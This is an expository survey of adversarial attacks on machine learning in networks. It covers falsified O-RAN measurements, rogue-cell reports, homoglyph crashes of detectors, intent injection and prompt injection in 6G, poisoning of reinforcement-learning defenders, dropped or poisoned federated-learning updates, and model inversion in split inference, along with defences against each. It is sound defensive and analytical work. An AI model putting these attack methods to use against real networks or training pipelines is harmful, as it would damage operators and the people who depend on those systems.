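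Chiejina and colleagues measured the effect on the network by having the device send data for 180 seconds, with the jammer on for the second half. Under both attacks, throughput fell and the share of blocks with errors rose. With the distilled detectors, throughput was comparable to its level without an attack. The researchers show these results as curves and give no single figure for the drop in throughput.

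The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, reduced throughput slightly more than projected gradient descent with five steps. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the first method's speed, since the malicious xApp has to alter the newest entry before the detector reads it.

Chiejina and colleagues chose a strong jammer so that failing to detect it would clearly slow the network. They left weaker jammers, which are harder to detect even without an attack, for later work.

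### Defensive distillation

The defence in the table's third row is called defensive distillation. A neural network first calculates a score *z*<sub>*i*</sub> for each possible answer and then converts the scores to probabilities:

*P*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*</sup>

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal. For example, scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent at *T* = 1, but 60 and 40 per cent at *T* = 10.

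Chiejina and colleagues trained a first model, the teacher, at a high temperature. They then trained a second model of the same design, the student, mostly to reproduce the teacher's softened probabilities and partly to give the correct answers. They used the student in the xApp. Training on softened probabilities is meant to make the student react less sharply to small changes in its input.

They also tried adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled altered examples to the training data. It hardly helped with spectrograms and helped somewhat with performance metrics. But they made the altered training examples with *ε* = 0.02 and tested with changes up to five times as large, so the comparison probably favours distillation.

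There is good reason to distrust the result for distillation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that their stronger attacks succeeded every time against image classifiers with this defence. Distillation had made the networks' scores much larger, which hid the gradient from simpler attacks without making the networks much harder to fool.

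The invented jammer detector shows how this happens. The gradient of its loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.27 for the jammed connection. Suppose the weights and the constant 1.8 were all 100 times larger. Every decision would stay the same, because *s* would keep its sign. But for the jammed connection, *s* would be 100 and 1 − *p* would be about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. A computer using ordinary precision would round *p* to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero, so the fast gradient sign method would change nothing. The same changes of 0.1 would still move *s* from 100 to −60, and an attacker could find those changes by using the gradient of *s* instead of the gradient of the loss.

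This may not be exactly what happened in the O-RAN experiment. The original defence trains the student at a high temperature and then lowers it, while Chiejina and colleagues describe a student trained at *T* = 1. They list Carlini and Wagner's attack among those they had not tried. Their results therefore support distillation against two simple attacks, but provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows of the defence and adapts to it.

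### Why make small changes at all?

The limit *ε* comes largely from research on images, where the attacker usually wants a change that people won't notice, but nobody looks at each entry in a controller's database as the loop runs. Chiejina and colleagues report that a person could see the changes to a spectrogram at *ε* = 0.03.

An xApp that can overwrite entries could replace a spectrogram that shows jamming with one from a minute without interference. This requires no gradient and no knowledge of the model. Distillation can't help, because the copy shows a real clean signal, which the model should classify as "no interference".

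Small changes are useful to an attacker if something else checks the data. An operator might run a program that looks for repeated entries or sudden jumps, and large changes might make other xApps that read the same entries behave oddly. A malicious xApp may also have no need to deceive another program if it can send its own commands to base stations, as Dayaratne and colleagues assume.

Access control would prevent the whole laboratory attack, whatever the value of *ε*. The operator would let only the program that receives the measurements write them to the database, while xApps could only read them. The receiving program could also sign each entry and its timestamp, so that an old entry would not pass as new.

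Some xApps, however, need to pass results to other xApps. One might predict a phone's throughput in each nearby cell, and another might use those predictions to decide which cell should serve the phone. A malicious prediction xApp could mislead the second xApp without exceeding its own permissions, as in the cross-app poisoning of SDN controllers.

According to Dayaratne and colleagues, a malicious xApp with permission to read the database could also use the stored data to work out how a model behaves and copy it, or to find out whether a particular person's data helped train it. They also describe attacks that bypass the database. For example, the lists that specify where xApps send their messages carry no proof of who issued them, so an attacker could issue a false list and redirect the messages to a fake xApp.

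Access control also can't show whether a measurement was true when it arrived.

### A cell that lies about itself

A cell is the area that one base station serves, and in some mobile networks different companies operate different cells. If a phone uses another company's cell, its home operator pays that company. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest company could falsify its cell's reports to attract more phones. The cell is supposed to send reports, so the database would accept the false ones even under strict access rules.

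The attack exploits traffic steering, which assigns phones to cells. One xApp picks out phones with unusual service quality, another predicts the quality each phone would get in neighbouring cells, and a third decides whether to move it. The malicious cell trains its own copy of the prediction model, then searches for small changes to its reports that raise the predicted quality, for example from "average" to "good". The search requires only the copy's outputs, not its gradients.

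Aizikovich and colleagues connected real O-RAN controller software to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. One cell served an average of 4.27 phones without the attack and 10.61 when it sent falsified reports. The paper's abstract describes this as a "248.5% greater" allocation, but 10.61 is 248.5 per cent of 4.27, which is an increase of 148.5 per cent. Almost all the extra phones came from one neighbouring cell, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. The phones may also get worse service, because the steering system moves them based on a false prediction.

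The same could happen in a network with only one operator if an attacker tampered with a cell's equipment before delivery.

Aizikovich and colleagues built MARRS to detect false reports using autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to compress data and then restore it. One trained only on honest reports should restore those well and false ones badly. MARRS compresses each cell's reports, adds the average of the other cells' compressed reports, and uses a second autoencoder to restore the original. If the restored report differs greatly from the original, MARRS marks the original as untrusted.

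MARRS caught every false report in the test, with an overall accuracy of 99.2 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.978 out of 1. The first autoencoder alone scored 0.964, so the information from other cells added little in this test.

The published figures imply that about 1 per cent of genuine reports caused a false alarm. At one report per second, each cell would produce roughly 850 false alarms a day. Aizikovich and colleagues eliminated the false alarms by having MARRS raise an alarm only after several suspicious reports in a row, but it then missed some falsified reports.

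Two features of the test made detection easier. The alarm threshold was set to give the best F1 score, which requires examples of the attack that a real operator may not have. And the malicious cell tried to deceive only the prediction model, not MARRS.

A check based on independent measurements would be harder for a cell to defeat. Just as CrossCheck compares measurements from the two ends of a link, a mobile operator could compare the quality a cell advertised with the quality phones got after moving there. This works only if the phones' measurements reach the controller by a route the cell doesn't control.

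### Letters that crash a detector

The shared database also holds the messages that phones and base stations exchange when they connect, and some xApps search these messages for attacks. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced a few letters in these messages with lookalikes from other alphabets. For example, a Cyrillic "С" looks like a Latin "C", but a computer stores it as a different character.

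In tests, all ten versions of an existing detector based on autoencoders, which examined between one and ten messages at a time, crashed at the first altered message. They crashed because the step that turns message names into numbers had no number for an unfamiliar name. As with the image detectors that counted unreadable files as genuine, the weakness was in the code around the model. A malicious xApp could use this weakness to switch off the detector before starting the real attack.

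Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues then gave the messages to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It processed all 1,016 messages without crashing and needed at most 0.07 seconds per message on a powerful graphics processor. But its F1 scores were only 0.087 to 0.319, depending on how many messages it received at once, while the autoencoders mostly scored above 0.75 on unaltered messages. The data contained 20 attacks, so a score of 0.319 could mean, for example, that the model detected 15 of them and raised 59 false alarms.

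The language model therefore ran reliably but was a poor detector. Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues expect better instructions to improve it. They altered only five messages, two of which were attacks, so the experiment can't show how well the model recognizes disguised attacks.

A simpler remedy for the crash would be a few lines of ordinary code that raise an alarm when a message has a name the mobile standards don't define, then let the autoencoder continue with the next message. The alarm is needed because such a name is strong evidence of tampering, and a detector that merely skipped unreadable messages would miss attacks.

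### False requests

In intent-based networking, an operator states the result it wants (an "intent"), such as priority for the cameras' traffic, and software works out the settings. Designers of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, want to use machine learning heavily for this. An attacker can then submit a false intent instead of falsifying a measurement.

Markovic (2026), in *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*, reports on a University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs study of this threat, *On Identifying Adversarial Intent Injection in AI-Native 6G Networks*. Using a stolen key to the interface that accepts requests, the attacker hides malicious requests among routine updates. These might redirect traffic or open a way back into the network. The researchers tested only whether they could detect the malicious requests, not what the requests would do to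 a network.

They built a set of 1,100 requests, partly with a language model. For the malicious ones, they wrote 20 attacks and made nine variants of each. One variant replaces a rule that blocks and logs certain traffic with one that sends it nowhere and logs less. A search for 88 suspicious terms found only about 10 per cent of the malicious requests, so wording alone rarely identified them.

The researchers then tested attacks in which malicious requests came at a steady pace, at random times, speeding up or slowing down. Their detectors examined up to six successive requests and flagged groups that probably contained a malicious one for a person to review. A detector trained on labelled examples caught between three-quarters and 96 per cent of the groups with malicious requests. A second detector, trained only on normal activity, did better on three of the four timing patterns but missed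 about a third of the malicious groups in the steady attack. An earlier detector that classifies each request separately caught roughly 50 to 60 per cent of malicious cases.

These numbers are hard to apply to a real network. Markovic gives no false-alarm rates for the new detectors, and a detector can catch more attacks just by flagging more groups. The researchers also switched some labels to represent unclear cases, marking 40 malicious requests as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious. If the set contained 200 malicious requests, as the 20 attacks and their variants suggest, then 90 of the 250 requests labelled malicious were harmless. Also, an attacker who needs only one false request leaves no pattern over time to detect.

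Ordinary limits on what each key can do would help here too. A key that a camera supplier uses to request bandwidth shouldn't be able to change where traffic goes. Checking the form of a request is not enough. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) notes that existing systems can check an intent's structure but can't assess its integrity before carrying it out.

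If a language model interprets the requests, an attacker might not need a key that permits the harmful change. A company allowed to send ordinary requests could hide instructions to the model in one of them, an attack called prompt injection. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) argues that the danger grows if one large model guides all the programs that run a network, because a flaw in that model then affects the entire network instead of one task. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection and falsified telemetry among the potential threats to such networks and calls for security tests designed for them. Both papers describe 6G networks that operators have not built yet.

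The checks also need time. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 systems that interpret requests or make similar decisions for a network. Fifty were described as fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but only four had measurements that matched the claim. In one of the paper's own tests, a system met a 10-second limit for every request that arrived alone. When about five requests arrived per second, a queue formed and the system missed the limit for all of them. An attacker with a stolen key might therefore be able to delay everyone else's requests just by sending many harmless ones.

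### Defenders that learn from false reports

Some researchers want a model to defend the network as well as run it. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained software agents to contain an intruder in an emulated network of 32 computers and 48 links. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total reward,

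*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

where *γ* is at most 1 and determines how much later rewards count. The agent estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and normally chooses the action with the highest value.

Here the state was a list of 80 zeros and ones that recorded whether each computer was compromised and whether each link was on. Through the SDN controller, the agent could disconnect and repair a computer, reconnect one, move a critical server or do nothing. It received a higher reward for keeping the server safe and many other computers connected to it. Two agents trained with different learning methods saved 21 and 20 of the 32 computers.

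Han and colleagues then let an attacker falsify two entries in the state at every step of training, making one compromised computer appear clean and one clean computer appear compromised. The attacker tried each possible change and chose the ones that most reduced the agent's estimate for its best action. The agents now saved only 3.3 and 4.9 computers on average.

This attacker could falsify reports about any computer and see inside the agent, which are strong assumptions. When Han and colleagues limited false reports to four particular computers, the attack weakened, but the agents still saved fewer than half of the computers on average. An attacker who planned the attack using a separately trained agent did almost as well as one who could see inside the real agent. The attack also worked when the attacker falsified reports only in the first three steps of each training round.

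Some of these reports would be fairly easy to falsify. In the limited attack on one agent, the two computers that appeared clean were among the three that the intruder held from the start, so the intruder only had to hide infections on computers it already controlled. Making a clean computer look infected is harder, although an intruder might manage it by sending suspicious traffic that seems to come from that computer.

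False rewards did much less damage. When the attacker reversed up to 5 per cent of the rewards, training took longer, but the agent still learned the best actions.

As a defence, Han and colleagues raised each positive reward by 5 per cent unless the agent had chosen the action at random. They reasoned that an action that earns a good reward is probably right, even if the attacker has made the next state look bad. The change made training much less vulnerable to one version of the attack. They call the results preliminary and did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

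In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023) adapted the attack to a contest between two learning agents and got mixed results. They used DDQN, one of Han and colleagues' learning methods, and N2D, a newer method that at first relies on a memory of successful actions. Each pairing played ten games at each of three maximum lengths.

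| Defender | Maximum turns | Losses without false reports | Losses with false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 5,000 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DDQN | 50,000 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DDQN | 500,000 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| N2D | 5,000 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| N2D | 50,000 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| N2D | 500,000 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten games are too few to support firm conclusions. Even the largest difference, from five losses to nine, would arise about one time in seven if the false reports had no effect. The results for the shortest games with false reports are also doubtful, because the first nine games have identical lengths in both pairings, which looks like a copying error.

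An agent that can disconnect computers also gives an attacker a new way to stop production in the four plants. If the attacker makes an edge server look infected, the agent may disconnect it. The company could require a person's approval before the agent disconnects an edge server, but a real intruder would then have more time to copy or alter the defect detector.

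## Federated training under an attacker who controls the network path

So far, the four plants have sent sampled pictures to the cloud for training. With federated learning, each plant would instead train the detector on its own pictures and send only its weight changes, called an update, to a server that combines the updates from all four. The pictures would stay in the plant, but the updates would still cross the network, and an attacker who controls the route, for example through a captured SD-WAN controller, could choose which ones arrive.

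### One round of federated learning

The server starts a round by sending the current weights to the participating sites, called clients. Each client *k* trains the model further on its own *n*<sub>*k*</sub> examples and returns new weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub>. The server then computes

*w* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*n*<sub>*k*</sub>/*n*) *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *n* is the total number of examples, and starts the next round with *w*. McMahan and colleagues introduced this rule, federated averaging, in 2017. Clients often send the difference between the new and old weights, which gives the same result.

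Suppose each of the four plants holds 1,000 pictures, so each counts for a quarter. Only the fourth plant's pictures show a certain hairline crack, and the detector needs a large value for one weight to recognize it. The first three plants return 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2 for this weight, and the fourth returns 1.0. The average is 0.325, and further rounds can raise it. If the fourth update doesn't arrive and the server averages the rest, the total *n* falls to 3,000, each remaining plant counts for a third, and the average is 0.1. The server reports no error, because the formula also works with three plants.

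### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the weights in an update, but an attacker on the path can still see who sends it, when, and roughly how large it is. A detector with ten million weights of four bytes each produces an update of 40 megabytes, which leaves the plant after a quiet period of training. The attacker can drop the update without decrypting it. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because the server can only check updates it receives.

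*FLARE* (2025) describes an observer at a Wi-Fi access point who uses device addresses to separate the encrypted traffic of different clients. This should be harder on 5G, where devices change their temporary identifiers. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) tested this separation on a working 5G network with three clients. The base station announces without encryption which device may send data, when and how much. The *FLINT* program collected 39,669 announcements under eight temporary identifiers and matched every one to the right device. It also usually identified which of three families of neural network a client was training.

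*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) recommends padding updates to a uniform size and sending them at random times. But when Shuvo and colleagues padded updates to 5 or 10 megabytes, their program still identified the family in about 80 per cent of cases. Even perfect padding wouldn't protect the fourth plant from an attacker who knows its address and drops everything it sends to the training server.

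### Choosing which clients to silence

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) describes this threat for federations with many clients, where the server picks a few at random for each round. The attacker wants the model to fail on one class of examples, such as a particular digit, so it looks for the clients whose updates improve the model on that class.

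With encrypted traffic, the attacker sees which clients take part in each round but can't read their updates. The attacker also has some examples of the target class, *D*\*, and gets the combined model *f*<sub>*t*</sub> after each round *t* by joining as an ordinary client. They calculate how much the round reduced the model's loss on those examples,

*L*<sub>*t*</sub> = ℓ(*f*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *D*\*) − ℓ(*f*<sub>*t*</sub>, *D*\*)

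and credit the result to every client in the round. Suppose the loss falls by 0.3 in a round with clients A and B, then rises by 0.1 in a round with B and C. A's average is 0.3, B's is 0.1 and C's is −0.1, so A looks most useful. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts to drop all updates from the clients with the highest averages.

Severi and colleagues simulated this on handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and short texts in 14 categories (DBPedia-14). They used 100 clients for the digits and 60 for each of the other datasets, and ten clients took part in each round. In the tests below, only 15 clients had examples of the target class, and these examples made up at least half of their data. The figures are the final accuracy on that class with encrypted traffic.

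| Clients dropped | Digits | Clothing | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 53% |
| 5 chosen by the attacker | 78% | 38% | 6% |
| 10 chosen by the attacker | 76% | 13% | 0% |
| 15 chosen by the attacker | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| 15 chosen at random | 82% | 50% | 45% |

The attack on digits was weak because the attacker mostly chose the wrong clients. After 30 rounds, fewer than 5 of the 15 clients it had chosen held the target digit, compared with 9 for clothing and 10 for texts. The attack was much stronger without encryption. When the attacker could read each update, dropping 15 clients cut accuracy on the digit to 2 per cent.

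The model's overall accuracy fell by only about 1 per cent on average in the encrypted tests. In a longer run on texts, dropping five clients cut accuracy on the target class from 54 to 12 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 94 to 91 per cent. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

These were simulations in which the server never re-requested a missing update. None of the studies in this section describes such an attack on a real federation.

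### Adding poisoned updates

An attacker may also control some of the clients. Severi and colleagues had such clients train on target examples with a false label and multiply their updates by ten, so that these would outweigh the honest ones. They tested two defences. Clipping shrinks any update *g* whose length exceeds a limit *C*:

*g* → *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖)

Up-sampling makes the server pick useful clients more often. The next table gives the final accuracy on one target class with encrypted traffic. The attacker dropped ten clients in the digits experiment and five in the others, and poisoned as many clients as it dropped.

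| Attack and defence | Digits | Clothing | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 47% | 54% |
| Dropping | 76% | 39% | 12% |
| Dropping, with up-sampling | 89% | 71% | 84% |
| Dropping and poisoning | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Dropping and poisoning, with clipping | 44% | 36% | 0% |
| Dropping and poisoning, with both defences | 71% | 69% | 79% |

Severi and colleagues found that poisoning is more effective than dropping clients if the server does not clip updates. Dropping matters more once the server clips them. In a test on digits with clipping and unencrypted traffic, dropping seven clients lowered accuracy from 80 to 59 per cent, poisoning seven lowered it to 66, and doing both lowered it to 40.

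In the paper's most prominent example, which also uses unencrypted traffic, dropping five clients cuts accuracy on a class of texts from 87 to 17 per cent. With encryption, accuracy on the same class fell to 22 per cent, so the result hardly depends on whether the traffic is encrypted.

Interference doesn't always add much to the damage from poisoning. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) combines poisoning with jamming of the most useful vehicles. In one set of tests, jamming the smallest group lowered average accuracy from 66 to 48 per cent. When the attacker poisoned a larger group of vehicles, accuracy was already down to 53 per cent, and the same jamming barely changed it.

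### How up-sampling works

The server finds useful clients by the same method as the attacker, using its own examples of the class, and doubles their chance of selection. If it favours 15 of 60 clients, they fill half the places in an average round instead of a quarter. This works because the attacker rarely finds all the useful clients, so the server can select the remaining ones more often.

The server usually has better information than the attacker because it can read each update. But some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined result. Up-sampling worked somewhat less well with secure aggregation. Against dropping and poisoning together, the two defences brought accuracy on the digit to 63 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without secure aggregation.

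Up-sampling often raised accuracy above the level reached with no attack. The target class was rare to begin with, so up-sampling the clients that hold it would have raised accuracy even without an attack. Comparing the defence with the "No attack" baseline therefore overstates how much of the attack's damage it undoes.

### The fourth plant

All four plants take part in every round, so the attacker's method would credit them equally and not show which one has the cracks. The attacker could instead block one plant at a time and see what the model fails to learn, or find out from an employee.

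Up-sampling also fails, because the server already invites the fourth plant to every round and no other plant can replace it. The server may also have no picture of the crack to test the model with.

Suppose 20 of the fourth plant's 1,000 pictures show the crack, and the company tests the detector on pictures with the same mix as all 4,000. The crack then appears in 0.5 per cent of the test pictures, so missing every one lowers the detector's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, say from 98.0 to 97.5 per cent. If the test pictures come from the other three plants, accuracy may not change. In either case, the fourth plant installs the new detector and lets cracked parts through.

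Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used real medical data, including heart-disease records from four hospitals, to measure how much accuracy falls when a site is absent. With one method of combining updates, leaving out the Hungarian hospital lowered accuracy by an average of 19.1 percentage points at the other three hospitals and by 34.4 points on the Hungarian hospital's own patients.

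The same attack could make an intrusion detector trained by several companies miss an attack that only one of them has seen.

### Late updates

An attacker can also delay an update. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that a server using secure aggregation may treat a client as absent if it doesn't respond before a timeout. A delay just longer than the timeout then has the same effect as dropping the update.

If the server waits for every client, the attack slows training instead. When Shuvo and colleagues jammed one client's radio link, the average round time rose from 44 to 243 seconds for one type of neural network and from 26 to 195 seconds for another. Total training time rose by about 150 per cent in both cases, but final accuracy hardly changed. They present the jamming as a use for their method of identifying which type of neural network a client is training, but it slowed both types, so an attacker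 wouldn't need to know the type.

In asynchronous federated learning, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives:

*w*<sup>*t*+1</sup> = *w*<sup>*t*</sup> − *η* *g*<sup>*t*−*τ*</sup>

Here, *η* sets the size of the step, and the client calculated *g* from a model that is now *τ* rounds old. Late updates no longer stall the others, but they may push the model in an outdated direction. In one of Shuvo and colleagues' tests, the model's loss kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped, and then recovered.

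### Robust aggregation when updates are missing

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of false updates. One such rule takes the median of each weight, which for four plants is the average of the two middle values. If an attacker in the fourth plant returned 1,000 for the weight in the example, the ordinary average would be about 250 and the median 0.15.

But the median is also 0.15 when the fourth plant's update of 1.0 is genuine, so the rule can't distinguish a plant with unusual data from one sending a false update. Dropping the genuine update lowers the median only to 0.1, because the median had already discarded most of the information in it.

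In tests, defences against malicious updates also suppressed honest ones. On the heart-disease data, Malkani found that the median gave the smallest hospital, whose updates differed most from the others, about half its normal influence. A version that weighted hospitals by their number of patients gave it none. Across the tests in *FUSE* (2026), a screen based on the size of updates rejected 22 to 36 per cent of honest updates from the clients whose data the model handles worst. The paper's own method rejected at most 10 per cent of them and still removed at least 86 per cent of the malicious updates.

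Two other aggregation rules, Krum and Bulyan, need more than four sites. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours and needs at least 2*f* + 3 clients to tolerate *f* malicious ones, or five for a single attacker. Bulyan, which builds on Krum, needs seven. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which with four sites gives the same result as the median.

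Robust aggregation can increase the accuracy lost when a participant is missing. When Malkani left out the largest of the four hospitals, accuracy at the others fell by 8.2 percentage points with a simple average and by 19.1 with the median. The median did better on skin images from six centres, where leaving out the largest centre reduced accuracy by 10.6 points with the average and 7.5 with the median.

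Dropping honest updates also helps an attacker who controls some clients, because a median needs an honest majority among the updates that arrive. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the expected share of malicious updates as

*q* = *f p*<sub>B</sub> / (*f p*<sub>B</sub> + (*N* − *f*) *p*<sub>H</sub>)

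where *f* of *N* clients are malicious, and *p*<sub>B</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client take part. With 9 malicious clients among 60, the share is 15 per cent if everyone takes part. If the attacker blocks 85 per cent of the honest updates, it rises to 9/(9 + 51 × 0.15), or 54 per cent. In the four plants, an attacker who controls one plant and blocks two others leaves the server with two updates, whose median is simply their average.

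### Filling in for an absent client

Maric and Abbas suggest requiring a minimum number of updates per round. In their simulations, where clients were absent at random, discarding rounds below the minimum prevented the errors caused by malicious majorities but slowed training. Saving updates until enough had arrived restored most of the speed. For the four plants, only a minimum of four protects the fourth plant, but that lets an attacker halt training by blocking any one plant.

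The server can also store a running average of each client's past updates and include it in the calculation when that client is absent, as *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes. Malicious clients then remain a minority in the calculation even if they are the majority in a round. The method stayed accurate when 20 per cent of clients were malicious and only a tenth of all clients took part in each round. But the stored value shrinks with every absence. If it shrinks by 10 per cent each time, only 12 per cent of the fourth plant's contribution is left after 20 missed rounds.

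Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, estimate what an absent client would have sent now:

*ĝ*<sub>*k*</sub> = *g*<sub>*k*</sub> + *H*<sub>*k*</sub>(*w*<sub>now</sub> − *w*<sub>then</sub>)

The server starts from the client's last update *g*<sub>*k*</sub> and corrects it for how the model has changed since, using an estimate *H*<sub>*k*</sub> of how the client's updates respond to such changes. It then takes the median of the real and estimated updates. In a test with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious, an attack designed to evade defences raised this method's error rate on small photographs from 23 to 35 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for an undefended system. Gao and colleagues tested the method against malicious clients, not an attacker on the network. If an attacker blocks the fourth plant from the first round, the server has no earlier update to estimate from. Even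 with an estimate, the median would still discount the plant's information about the crack.

Another approach gives more weight to clients whose updates rarely arrive. *FedeRage* (2026) does this because plain averaging favours clients that are often available. If a plant's updates arrive half the time, each could count double, but no weight can compensate for a plant whose updates never arrive. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) notes that research widely assumes clients are absent independently of one another, and it makes the same assumption. An attacker who blocks several chosen plants at once violates this assumption.

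*Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) handles clients that never return by reconstructing data from their earlier models or updates. This improved accuracy more than simpler methods. But if the server can reconstruct the fourth plant's pictures, the company loses much of the privacy it wanted from federated learning.

### Telling an attack from an outage

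With only four plants, the server detects a missing update immediately but cannot determine the cause. A cut cable, a crashed training program and an attacker can all stop an update from arriving.

The company can check whether the plant's other traffic still arrives. If load reports get through and only the updates fail, the line is probably working. The plant can also send the update by another route, such as a mobile connection, which would carry 40 megabytes in 32 seconds at 10 megabits a second. If updates arrive that way but repeatedly fail on the usual route, the company should investigate the usual one, although the cause could be a badly configured firewall rather than an attacker.

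*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends tracking absences over time to see whether clients disappear at crucial stages of training. If outages were equally likely at each plant, the chance that six separate outages would all hit the fourth would be (1/4)<sup>6</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. But the fourth plant may have the worst connection, so the company should compare these outages with its record from before training began. A patient attacker could also drop only some of the updates to stay close to the normal rate.

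The company can protect itself without knowing the cause. Malkani advises monitoring accuracy at each hospital separately. Before installing any new detector, the fourth plant could likewise test it on the plant's own stored pictures, one type of defect at a time. The test needs no network connection, so an attacker on the path can't interfere with it. If the new detector misses the hairline crack, the plant can keep its current one or use the version it trained itself.

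The company could also refuse to release any detector unless all four plants contributed to its training. An attacker could then delay new versions, but the company would notice that much sooner than a missing half percentage point of accuracy.

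## Inference divided between device and cloud, and what its traffic reveals

A device and a cloud server can share the work of running a model, just as the plants in federated learning share the work of training one. In split inference, the device runs the model's first layers and sends the resulting numbers to the server, which runs the remaining layers.

### One picture through a divided network

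Suppose the company wants a better defect detector that is too large for its edge servers. It could divide the detector like this:

1. The edge server shrinks the picture *x* to 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values.
2. It runs the first layers, *f*<sub>1</sub>, which turn the picture into a tensor (a block of numbers), *v* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*).
3. It sends *v* to the cloud.
4. The cloud server runs the other layers, *f*<sub>2</sub>, and returns the result *f*<sub>2</sub>(*v*).

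*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) presents splitting a model between device and cloud as a compromise between running it all on a small device, which has limited capacity, and sending raw data to the cloud, which uses bandwidth and reduces privacy. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that splitting lets a company that sells access to a model keep most of it on its own servers.

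The saving in bandwidth depends on where the company divides the network:

| What the plant sends | Size | Bytes per number | Total bytes | At 50 pictures a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shrunken picture | 224 × 224 × 3 | 1 | 150,528 | 60 Mbit/s |
| An early tensor | 56 × 56 × 64 | 4 | 802,816 | 321 Mbit/s |
| A late tensor | 7 × 7 × 512 | 4 | 100,352 | 40 Mbit/s |

An early split sends more than five times as much data as the picture. A late split saves a third, but the edge server must run most of the network, which is the work the company wanted to avoid. Storing each number in one byte would shrink both tensors to a quarter of their size, usually with some loss of accuracy, but the early tensor would still be larger than the picture.

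### Reconstructing the picture

In split inference, the server may be able to calculate the picture from the tensor it receives. Withholding the picture itself may therefore protect privacy less than many people think.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, *a* and *b*, and the first layer outputs 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If the server receives 7 and 2, the pixels must be 3 and 1. If the layer outputs only *a* + *b* and the server receives 4, many pictures fit, and the server can only estimate which is most likely.

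For a real network, He and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem:

minimise over *x*: ‖*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) − *v*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ* TV(*x*)

The first term measures how far a candidate picture's tensor is from the one the server received. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth pictures over random speckle. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker starts with a grey picture, calculates how to change each pixel to reduce the total, and repeats this 500 to 5,000 times.

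This method requires knowing the device's layers. An attacker who can only query them can send in pictures, collect the resulting tensors, and train a second network to turn tensors back into pictures. An attacker who can't query them can train a substitute for them that gives correct answers when joined to the server's layers.

He and colleagues tested these attacks on small colour photographs and a network with six convolutional layers, which look for local patterns. The table shows how similar each reconstructed picture is to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers treated any reconstruction scoring below 0.3 as unrecognizable.

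| Attacker | Split after layer 1 | Split after layer 4 | Split after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the device's layers | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Can query them, has similar photographs | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Can query them, has only random noise to send | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Can't query them, knows their structure, has similar photographs | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Querying the device worked about as well as knowing its layers, provided the attacker had similar photographs. Keeping the device's weights secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can send pictures through it. A thief who takes an edge server may be able to both read the weights and send pictures through the server.

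He et al. recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device. Such a layer mixes values from the whole image, and reconstructions from its output were much worse than those from earlier layers. But designers usually run these layers in the cloud.

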